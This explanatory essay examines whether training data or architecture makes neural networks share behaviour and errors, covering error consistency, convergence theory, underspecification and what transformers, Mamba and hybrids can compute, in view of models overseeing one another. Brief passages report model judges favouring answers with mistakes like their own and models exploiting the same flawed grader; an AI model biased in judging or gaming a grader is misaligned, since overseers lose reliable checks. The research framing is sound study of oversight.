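# Whether training data or architecture drives shared behavior in neural networks

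## The question, the original claim and the terms

A neural network is a program that gets its behavior from training, in which an optimizer adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The people who build the network choose these examples, called the training data, and its architecture, the structure of the computation, which is fixed before training sets the weights. Networks trained on the same data often behave alike, and researchers disagree about how much of the similarity comes from the data and how much from the architecture. The answer matters to anyone who wants several AI models to catch one another's mistakes, because the models need to make different mistakes, and it is unclear whether changing the architecture is enough or whether they need different data.

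James Betker (2023) had trained generative models at OpenAI for almost a year when he wrote the June blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. He claimed that nearly any model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point" as others trained on the same dataset. His examples were image generators. Large diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, produced the same images whether they used convolutions (filters that slide over small patches of pixels) or a vision transformer. So did models that generate a picture piece by piece, in order. Betker concluded that the dataset determines behavior, that architecture, optimizer and training settings do not, and that a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" therefore refers to a dataset.

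The post records the impression of someone who had watched an unusual number of training runs. That experience gives the impression some weight, but the post contains no measurements, so readers can't check it. Ten months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted its central passage on his blog.

In a later online discussion, Betker narrowed the claim considerably. He granted that a weak design can stay behind no matter how much data it gets. He had meant that two networks with the same basic components give strikingly similar *typical* responses if both are large enough and trained for long enough on the same dataset. He also described a bet about two pairs of models. The first pair is a transformer and a Mamba model (both explained below), each trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The second is two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments.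 All four models are brought to the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Betker expected nearly identical average responses from the first pair and quite different ones from the second.

This is much easier to defend than the slogan, partly because it claims much less. Holding the exam score equal excludes one way architecture could make a difference. "The same basic components" is also vague, since the bet pairs a transformer with a model that lacks the transformer's most distinctive part. Typical responses are the wrong place to look for independent mistakes. Two models could answer ninety-nine prompts alike and differ on the hundredth, which may be the only prompt that matters if one model is checking the other.

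### Four kinds of language model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are autoregressive, which means they are trained to predict each token from the tokens before it.

A transformer uses an operation called attention, which lets each position in a text draw information directly from other positions. For each new token, an attention layer compares it with every earlier token, so the model must store a representation of each one. This store grows in proportion to the text's length, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of that length. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, an essay by one of the designers of Mamba, likens this to a database that saves every observation for later reference.

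State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, store the preceding text in a fixed-size memory called the state. At each token the model computes new state = A × old state + B × current input, then computes its output from the new state. In early versions A and B stayed the same throughout a text. Mamba makes them depend on the input, which allows the model to keep some tokens and let others fade. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the model cannot recover anything the state has lost. Goomba Lab compares this kind of memory to a brain and gives the example of a phone book, which a state-space model cannot memorize in one pass and then recite. Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* argues that any model with a fixed-size memory will have the same trouble, whatever its design. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces a more expressive rule for updating the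 state.

Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones. According to Goomba Lab, dozens of research groups have found that the best mixture has three to ten state-space layers for every attention layer and predicts text better than attention alone. NVIDIA and Tencent have built large models this way. Hybrids complicate the question of independent errors because they still contain attention and may keep any failures that come with it.

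A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in hidden tokens rather than writing from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights. For each training text, the researchers draw a random masking rate t between 0 and 1, hide each token with that probability, and train the network to predict the hidden tokens from the context on both sides. The model starts an answer with every token hidden, predicts them all at once, hides some of the predictions again (in one version, those with the lowest confidence), and repeats until no tokens are hidden.

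### Data, architecture and training objective

LLaDA's network is a transformer, although people often classify diffusion language models as new architectures. Nie and colleagues changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. LLaDA minimizes its error on the hidden tokens, weighted by 1/t, whereas an autoregressive model minimizes its error in predicting the next token. LLaDA also makes one change to the computation by dropping the causal mask, the rule that prevents a position in an ordinary language model from drawing on later positions.

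The distinction affects what a comparison can show. At a size of 1 billion weights, Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA and an autoregressive baseline the same architecture, data and other settings, so any difference between those two points to the objective and the missing mask. Their better-known comparison is between LLaDA 8B and Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which score almost the same on MMLU (65.9 and 65.4) but well apart on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (49.8 and 57.6). The BBH gap can't simply be attributed to diffusion, because LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 on 15 trillion, from different collections, and Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in data explain much of the pattern. LLaDA also largely avoids the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails on "B is A". Since LLaDA is a transformer, the transformer architecture alone can't explain the curse.

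Comparisons of released models usually can't separate the effects of data and architecture, because two companies' products differ in data, size and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining on general text), and often in architecture too. Matched training runs avoid this problem because they share their data and most settings and differ in one factor. They are expensive, so they tend to be small.

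"Different data" can mean different documents from the same distribution or different kinds of data. If two models were each trained on one half of a single web crawl, their training sets would share no documents but would contain much the same facts and popular errors. The Pile and Reddit comments, by contrast, differ in kind. Evidence about one sort of difference doesn't automatically apply to the other.

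The effect of architecture can also depend on how the data is prepared, so the effects of the two factors can't simply be added together. Goomba Lab trained transformers and Mamba models on the same educational web text, split into single bytes (roughly, letters) instead of tokens. Mamba predicted the text better, even when the transformer used twice the computation. According to the lab's essay, with ordinary tokens the two would perform about equally, or the transformer would do slightly better.

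### What "the same behavior" can mean

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people measuring different things under one name.

In the loosest sense, two models share behavior if their average scores are equal. This is easy to check but is weak evidence that they behave alike, because two models that each get half of a test right may have failed on opposite halves. For example, Mamba and a transformer can predict ordinary text about equally well on average, but the transformer is much better at finding a number in a long phone book included in its prompt.

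A closer comparison is to check, item by item, whether two models give the same answers. But accurate models agree often, however they work internally. For example, if two models are each 95% accurate, both must be right on at least 90% of the items. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, add that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

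When models are supposed to check one another, the relevant kind of shared behavior is making the same errors. This can mean failing on the same items or, more strictly, giving the same wrong answers to them.

Finally, two models can have similar internal representations, the patterns of activity that an input produces inside the network. Models that behave alike need not have similar representations. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, which return identical lists by different steps. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a version of this for a broad class of networks, showing that two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to every output and still have dissimilar representations. Klabunde and colleagues note, however, that if two models' outputs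 differ clearly, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

One team can find that architecture hardly matters for average loss while another finds that it matters a lot for copying a long string, and both can be right. Betker's clarified claim is about typical answers, not errors, so evidence for it does not settle whether models fail independently.

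### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a standard way to measure shared errors. They mark each model right or wrong on every item, count how often the marks match, and correct for the matches that accuracy alone would produce. The result, error consistency, is a version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

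Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would both be right, plus the chance that they would both be wrong.

Take two models that are each 80% accurate and whose marks match on 90% of the items. Independent models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Counted out over 100 items:

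| Outcome | Independent models | The two models in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 5 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |

The bottom row is more worrying than the difference in agreement, 90% instead of 68%. It shows that the two models fail together almost four times as often as independent ones would. When the first model is wrong, the second is wrong too in 15 cases out of 20.

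A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the models succeed and fail on exactly the same items. Pairs of people in one of the image-recognition tests by Geirhos and colleagues averaged 0.33, and the most similar pair of networks in the study reached 0.79. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, kappa can be read as a proportion of copied results. A kappa of 0.69, for example, is what would result if the second model copied the first one's result (right or wrong) on 69% of items and responded independently on the rest.

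This reading of kappa fails when the models' accuracies differ. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, and the weaker model fails on every item that the stronger one gets wrong. The weaker model is then useless for catching the stronger one's mistakes, yet kappa is only 0.29, because the gap in accuracy limits how high it can go. Near-perfect models are also a problem. If exactly one of the two models makes no errors, kappa is 0 regardless of what the other does. Klein and colleagues also found that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2, so small differences between published values are often meaningless.

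Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and propose a variant that compares the probabilities each model gives to every answer option. Their objection matters a good deal when models vote, because a shared wrong answer can easily win a majority, while scattered ones rarely do.

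### Why shared errors matter

If three models are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. With fifteen such models, the figure passes 99%. Real models fall well short of that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

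Besides having models vote, developers increasingly have one model grade or supervise another. The danger there is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. Using a different company's model as the judge therefore does not by itself remove the bias.

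*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked fifteen models for rough numerical estimates (Fermi problems). The models erred on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of models once the study limited the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. These results don't identify the cause. The study lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Its audit largely rules out the answer key, since removing the suspect items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. The other two causes call for different remedies. A new architecture trained on the same text could easily repeat errors that came from the text, and different training data might not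 help much if the questions are misleading.

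## What theory predicts when models share their training data

There is a mathematical reason to expect models trained on the same text to agree, even about things the text gets wrong. It is the strongest argument for Betker's claim, though he did not give it in his post, and it shows why he needed the condition of "enough weights and training time".

### The cross-entropy argument

An autoregressive model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average over the text is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

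average loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. It does not depend on the network's parameters (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026), so training can reduce only the second part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over text drawn from the data, of log(data's probability / model's probability) for the next token. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) proves that any small departure from a perfect match raises the loss.

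The formula does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities, so every architecture that can represent the data distribution has the same optimum, which is that distribution. If a common question gets a particular wrong answer 30% of the time in the training text, the ideal transformer and the ideal Mamba model would both give that answer 30% of the time. Training on different documents from the same distribution would not change the optimum.

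Real models only get close to the optimum. Pinsker's inequality converts closeness in loss into closeness in behavior. It uses the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

total-variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms. If two models are each 0.02 nats above the optimum on average, each has an average distance of at most √0.01 = 0.1 from the data. By the triangle inequality, the two models are on average at most 0.2 apart. In a context where the distance is exactly 0.2, a next token with 70% probability under one model has between 50% and 90% probability under the other.

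The result depends heavily on the gap above the optimum being only 0.02 nats. At 0.5 nats, the same calculation allows the two models to be a distance of 1 apart, which rules out nothing. Nobody can measure this gap for real text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gap, a KL divergence, depends on the true distribution of the data, which is unknown. Researchers can measure a model's total loss but not how much of it is entropy.

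Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, found a way to prove agreement without a near-perfect fit. They start from an identity for models that predict numbers. If D is the average squared difference between two models' predictions and MSE is mean squared error, then

D = 2 × (MSE of model 1 + MSE of model 2 − 2 × MSE of their average)

If two models each have a mean squared error of 0.10 and averaging their predictions lowers it to 0.09, then D, the mean squared difference between their predictions, is 0.04. If averaging doesn't reduce the error, the models agree. Averaging two networks of size n gives a network of size 2n. So if doubling the size would barely reduce the error, any two near-optimal networks of size n must agree closely, even if both predict badly. The proof holds even if the two models train on separate samples, as long as the samples come from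 the same distribution.

The identity holds for any pair of predictors, but the theorem about neural networks assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size. It covers squared error and similar losses. The theorem is good evidence that models can agree without being excellent predictors, but it doesn't prove that a transformer and a Mamba model will agree when predicting text.

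The cross-entropy argument also implies that changing the training distribution should change the model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* by training transformers from scratch on four text collections with the same recipe. For their largest models, accuracy rose as a collection's word frequencies got closer to the benchmark's, on all eight benchmarks compared. Models trained on random subsets of a single collection scored nearly the same. These are average scores from one architecture, so they support Betker's claim about data but don't test the claim about architecture.

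### What a small average gap permits

A low average loss can hide large disagreements in rare contexts. Suppose a model gives the correct token 1% and a wrong one 99% at a position where the data almost always continues with the correct token. Its loss there is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. A model with an average gap of 0.02 nats could do this at 0.02 / 4.6 = 0.43% of positions, or about one in 230, if it is perfect everywhere else. A second model with the same loss could make its confident mistakes at the same positions or at entirely different ones. The bound allows either, so it doesn't settle whether the two models' departures from the data are independent, but it does predict that they will share the data's own mistakes.

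That calculation is a worst case. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) examined OLMo 2, a family of open language models, and found that pretrained models usually make milder errors. The models spread some probability over continuations that don't occur in the data, and are less prone to overconfidence in a single token.

Small per-token divergences also add up over a long answer. At 0.02 nats per token, the total divergence after 25 tokens is 0.5 nats, and the bound on the distance between the two models' complete answers is 1. Chen and colleagues confirmed in a graph-reasoning task that total divergence grew in proportion to sequence length.

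Nobody can measure how far a model is from the true distribution, but the distance between two models is easy to measure. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured it for the smaller Pythia transformers, which have 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, they compared five training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial weights. The runs first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart sharply as they began to use context, and after about 2,000 steps the larger ones slowly came back together. The loss fell throughout, so the models kept getting closer to the data even while they were moving apart.

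The smallest models never converged again. On rare tokens, the runs differed more after training than before it, when every model gave all tokens about the same probability. Convergence increased with model size, and today's models are thousands of times larger than these. But the disagreement is concentrated in rare words and in content words such as nouns, where factual errors are most likely.

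### Inputs outside the data

The KL divergence weights each context by its probability in the data. Contexts that never occur have a weight of zero, so two models can both be optimal and respond to them in completely different ways.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the rule that a's come first, but a model can still complete it with equal numbers of a's and b's. The transformer did this for 43.7% of such prompts. They then trained two more transformers, one with an extra loss term that rewarded equal numbers on these prompts and the other with a term that discouraged them. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their completions differed widely.

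Reizinger and colleagues also proved a version for prompts that are merely very rare. Under a standard theoretical model of text, they took a distribution that can learn a task from examples in the prompt and constructed another that cannot, even though it is arbitrarily close to the first in KL divergence. An ability that people value can therefore have almost no effect on the loss.

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures, including an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), Mamba and a transformer, on the same artificial languages. In the second language below, b's come first and the number of a's is even. They gave each model prompts that broke the rule about order and counted how often it still obeyed the rule about number.

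| Model | Test loss, equal a's and b's | Number rule kept | Test loss, even number of a's | Number rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.037 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.038 | 96% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.039 | 7% |

The models behave differently even though their losses are nearly equal. In the second language, the transformer followed the number rule only 16% of the time even on ordinary prompts, so its failures weren't limited to unfamiliar inputs. The figures have large error bars because each is an average over five runs that often differed a lot. These are also toy languages with hard rules, whereas few things are strictly impossible in natural text. It is also unclear how much of a deployed model's input counts as "outside the data".

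The argument also assumes enough capacity, data and training. Some architectures lack the capacity for some data; for example, a model with a fixed-size memory can't match text that repeats a very long list. The assumption of enough data is doubtful because almost every long passage occurs only once in a training set, so the model sees a single example of what follows it. The model has to estimate the rest of the distribution from similar passages, and which passages count as similar depends on the model.

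### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices determine which one it returns. They retrained production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing little more than the random seed. Scores on ordinary test data stayed the same, but scores on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs, varied from run to run.

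McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

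D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the data favors the wrong answer. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training images, so any model that fits those images well will use them. Changing the architecture shouldn't help with such errors, because the best fit to the data includes them. Errors caused by underspecification can differ between models, but also between two runs of a single architecture. So when a transformer and a Mamba model disagree on unusual inputs, the disagreement can be attributed to architecture only if it is greater than that between two transformers trained with different seeds.

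### A shared bias toward simple functions

Many solutions can fit the same training data, but networks don't settle on them at random. A popular explanation is that all networks are biased toward simple solutions. Researchers often measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If different architectures share this bias, that would be a reason to expect them to converge even on inputs that the cross-entropy argument doesn't cover.

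In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that map seven bits to one, which have 128 possible inputs. After training on 64 of them, 2^64 functions still fit perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64. Real networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple. The researchers traced this to a bias that exists before training. When a network's weights are random, the probability that it computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. When they weakened the bias by starting one type of network with larger weights, it learned more complicated functions and made more errors on simple targets.

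A theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) suggests why the bias might not depend much on architecture. Training usually includes weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store weights at fixed precision, Musat proved that the smallest total weight needed to compute a function grows like K / log K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The proof uses a looped transformer, but the result holds for any such network with unlimited working memory. Ordering complicated functions by the smallest total weight they need would therefore give about the same order for two very different architectures. However, the theorem describes the smallest possible weights, which ordinary training may not find, and Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that typical weights do not follow the same rule.

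Experiments show that the bias varies in strength. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of bits after randomly flipping some of the bits. When the task was to report the majority value of a few bits, the median transformer performed better under moderate noise than the best of 300 LSTMs. On more irregular functions, transformers scored almost as well as possible on noisy inputs but failed on clean ones, because they had learned a simpler function than the true one. LSTMs also failed, but for other reasons. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a similar trade-off when comparing transformers with plain fully connected networks. The transformers handled noise better but were worse at learning complicated patterns. This comparison is less controlled, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different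 training settings.

A strong simplicity bias can be consistent with McCoy and colleagues' view that their BERT models varied because neural networks have too little bias. The networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiments have a very strong bias compared with a random choice among 2^64 functions, yet different starting weights still led them to many different functions. Models with a strong simplicity bias will also tend to make the same mistake when the truth is more complicated than the simplest rule that fits the data.

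### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, where the text is fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples: it generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If one run happens to find a good strategy early, the model will use that strategy more often and get more training on it, while the model in another run may never try it. Small differences can therefore grow, and there is no fixed distribution to make the two models converge again.

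This objection is serious, and it has become more important as developers have put more computation into reinforcement learning. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI said the model had used as much computation for this stage as for pretraining. Informal accounts from OpenAI also describe repeating the stage with only the seed changed and getting a model with a slightly different personality, which is what the objection predicts, though this evidence is only anecdotal.

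Part of the convergence argument can be rescued. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the optimum is

new probability ∝ pretrained probability × exp(reward / β)

This optimum is unique, so two identical pretrained models with the same rewards would have the same target. But the formula only rescales the pretrained probabilities, so any differences between the starting models remain. With no penalty and a grader that marks answers right or wrong, the objective is again underspecified, because every model that always gives accepted answers is optimal, however it arrives at them.

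Work by Chen and colleagues supports another reply, that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what pretraining has made likely enough to sample. They proved that a simpler procedure, drawing N answers and keeping the best, succeeds if and only if the pretrained model gives good answers enough probability, a condition they call coverage. The same requirement is plausible for reinforcement learning but less well understood.

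Coverage limits how far models can drift, but it doesn't guarantee that they start from the same place. Suppose a strategy appears in one of every 1,000 answers in the data. One model reproduces that rate, and another uses the strategy once in a million answers. The second model's extra loss is only about 0.006 nats over the whole answer, but in 1,000 attempts the first has a 63% chance of using the strategy at least once and the second has a 0.1% chance. Two models with nearly equal loss could therefore easily have different skills after reinforcement learning. They may still share faults, because if both train against the same flawed grader, both get rewarded for exploiting the same flaw.

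## What theory says each architecture can and cannot compute

According to the cross-entropy argument, architectures are interchangeable as long as each can represent the data distribution. When an architecture can't do this for some task, shared training data won't make the models converge. Theorists have concentrated on two such tasks. A model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy an arbitrarily long input. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track something that changes step by step over an arbitrarily long input, though the proof depends on an open conjecture.

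### Copying and the size of memory

Suppose a model reads a random text and must then repeat it. A recurrent model has to write its answer from its state alone, since it can't look back at the text. If the state holds b bits, it has at most 2^b possible values. Each value leads to one answer if the model always picks the most probable token, so the model can repeat at most 2^b different texts. If the text carries B bits of information, there are 2^B equally likely texts, and

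share of texts copied correctly ≤ 2^b / 2^B = 2^(b − B)

A state that is one bit too small can therefore copy at most half of the texts, and one that is ten bits too small can copy at most one in 1,024. Researchers at the Kempner Institute proved this for every model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many weights it has or how much it computes at each token. The proof doesn't depend on how the model is trained, so better data can't help.

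They also constructed a two-layer transformer that can copy very long random texts. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run of tokens in the input, and writes the token that follows it. This doesn't contradict the bit count, because a transformer's store of earlier tokens grows with the text. The method fails if the same run occurs twice with different continuations. Trained transformers also failed to copy strings that contained long repeats, which suggests they had learned a similar method.

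A random decimal digit carries log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits, so a phone book with 1,000 ten-digit numbers carries about 33,200 bits, not counting the names. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model with 7 billion weights in which each recurrent layer stores about 550,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. A single layer has room for the phone numbers about 265 times over, which is well within the bound. If a recurrent model of this kind fails on 1,000 entries, lack of space need not be the reason.

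Experiments suggest that learning is often the obstacle. The Kempner Institute researchers trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba learned the task but needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. They then trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them copied perfectly, and tested them on longer strings. Mamba's and an LSTM's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Mamba can't have run out of memory just past 50 letters, since it had copied 300 in the other experiment. It had apparently learned a procedure that worked only for the lengths in its training data.

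Merrill and colleagues found failures on much shorter inputs. They trained small models to read a list of zeros and ones and report the entry at a given position. With 128 entries, a transformer was nearly perfect, while a purely recurrent model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute the recurrent model's errors to its bounded state, but the copying bound can't explain them, because 128 bits fit into eight 16-bit numbers. More likely, the model didn't learn to store the entries in a way that let it retrieve each one separately.

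Some of Mamba's weaknesses come from parts of the architecture other than its memory. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models by showing them several orderings of the same three numbers, followed by one of those orderings in reverse, and asking where the original had appeared. Transformers learned this easily, but Mamba struggled. The paper traces the difficulty to a convolution that blends each token with its neighbors before the recurrent memory receives it. The convolution blends 4, 7, 9 differently from 9, 7, 4, which makes the two hard to match. Adding a path around the convolution improved Mamba's performance significantly, so designers can address this architectural weakness while keeping the fixed-size state.

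### Following objects through swaps

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 1 and 5. The ball moves from position 1 to 3, then to 5, then back to 1. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends up in position 3, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough to find it. Finding the ball is an example of state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from a sequence of changes. A program that exchanges the values of its variables poses the same problem, and so do some chess notations.

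To track objects through a series of swaps, a recurrent network can in principle keep the current arrangement in its state and update it at every swap. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and passes them through a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied one swap, a 32-layer model could handle only 32 swaps. It could do better by combining neighboring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, so a long enough sequence would need more rounds than the model has layers.

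The formal version of this argument uses two classes of problems from circuit complexity, which studies how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

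In both TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. As Merrill and colleagues explain, earlier work established that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is NC¹-complete, so a TC⁰ solution to it would give a TC⁰ solution to every problem in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

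A transformer can avoid this limit in two ways. The theorem applies to arbitrarily long sequences, so a deep model may still handle every length used in practice. The theorem also assumes that the model must answer immediately. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a proof looks distant. It would have to show that some problem in NC¹ can't be solved with polynomially many gates at any fixed depth. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) notes that even for threshold circuits only two layers deep, the best lower bounds had stayed below n² gates for a decade. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analog of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that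 the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. Widely trusted conjectures can also turn out to be false. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve.

Transformers would keep some of their limits even if this conjecture also proved false. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reviews results for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. These models cannot determine whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd or even number of ones. This task, called parity, is equivalent to following a ball between two cups. The result holds whether or not TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

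### Why Mamba shares the transformer's limit

Mamba, too, can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to earlier work that Merrill and colleagues summarize. This limits its state tracking, even though it is a recurrent model that updates its memory at every token. The limit comes from A, the matrix that multiplies the old state at each update. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each stored number by its own factor and never moves information from one place in the memory to another. The effect of many updates on a stored number is then a product of factors, which a circuit of fixed depth can compute.

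Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, has a matrix that can mix entries. Leaving aside a decay factor, it multiplies the old state by

I − β k kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number. Both k and β depend on the current token. Suppose the memory contains the numbers 7 and 3, and k = (1, −1)/√2. The update then keeps their sum the same and multiplies their difference by 1 − β. With β = 1, the difference disappears and the memory becomes 5 and 5. With β = 2, the difference changes sign, which swaps the numbers to 3 and 7.

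The factor 1 − β is one of the matrix's eigenvalues, the amounts by which it stretches or flips particular directions. The original Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so this eigenvalue is never negative and a full swap is impossible. Merrill and colleagues let β go up to 2, which allows a model with fixed-precision numbers to solve the five-cup problem and every other state-tracking problem with a finite number of states. Several large hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use the version without negative eigenvalues, so having Gated DeltaNet layers does not guarantee that a model can solve these problems.

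*Mamba-3* instead uses complex numbers in the state, so an update can rotate a stored value as well as shrink it. Rotating a value by half a turn multiplies it by −1. The model solved arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than guessing. The limit therefore comes from particular update rules, so a newer state-space model may not have the weaknesses that researchers found in an older one.

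An earlier theorem showed that linear recurrent models without negative eigenvalues can't compute parity, but it assumed exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet that has no negative eigenvalues but computes parity by exploiting rounding.

### What a mixture of attention and recurrence can do

Attention is good at looking things up and the right kind of recurrence is good at state tracking, so a hybrid should be good at both. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can also solve problems neither component can solve alone. In their example, state-based recall, the model receives a long list of bits and five variables, each containing a position in the list. A series of swaps exchanges the variables' values, and the model must then report the bit at the position stored in the first variable.

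A purely recurrent model fails when the list is too long for its state. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer fails when there are too many swaps. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the final position with attention. It can also look up all five bits first and then swap them. The proof uses negative eigenvalues and an idealized form of attention that gives equal weight to the best matches and ignores everything else.

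A further theorem covers models that can add blank tokens to their input as working space. With enough blank tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, including deciding whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true, while transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

On these tasks, a well-trained hybrid could catch a transformer's mistakes in state tracking and a recurrent model's mistakes in recall. Neither of those models could catch many of the hybrid's mistakes, because the hybrid would mostly fail where they also fail.

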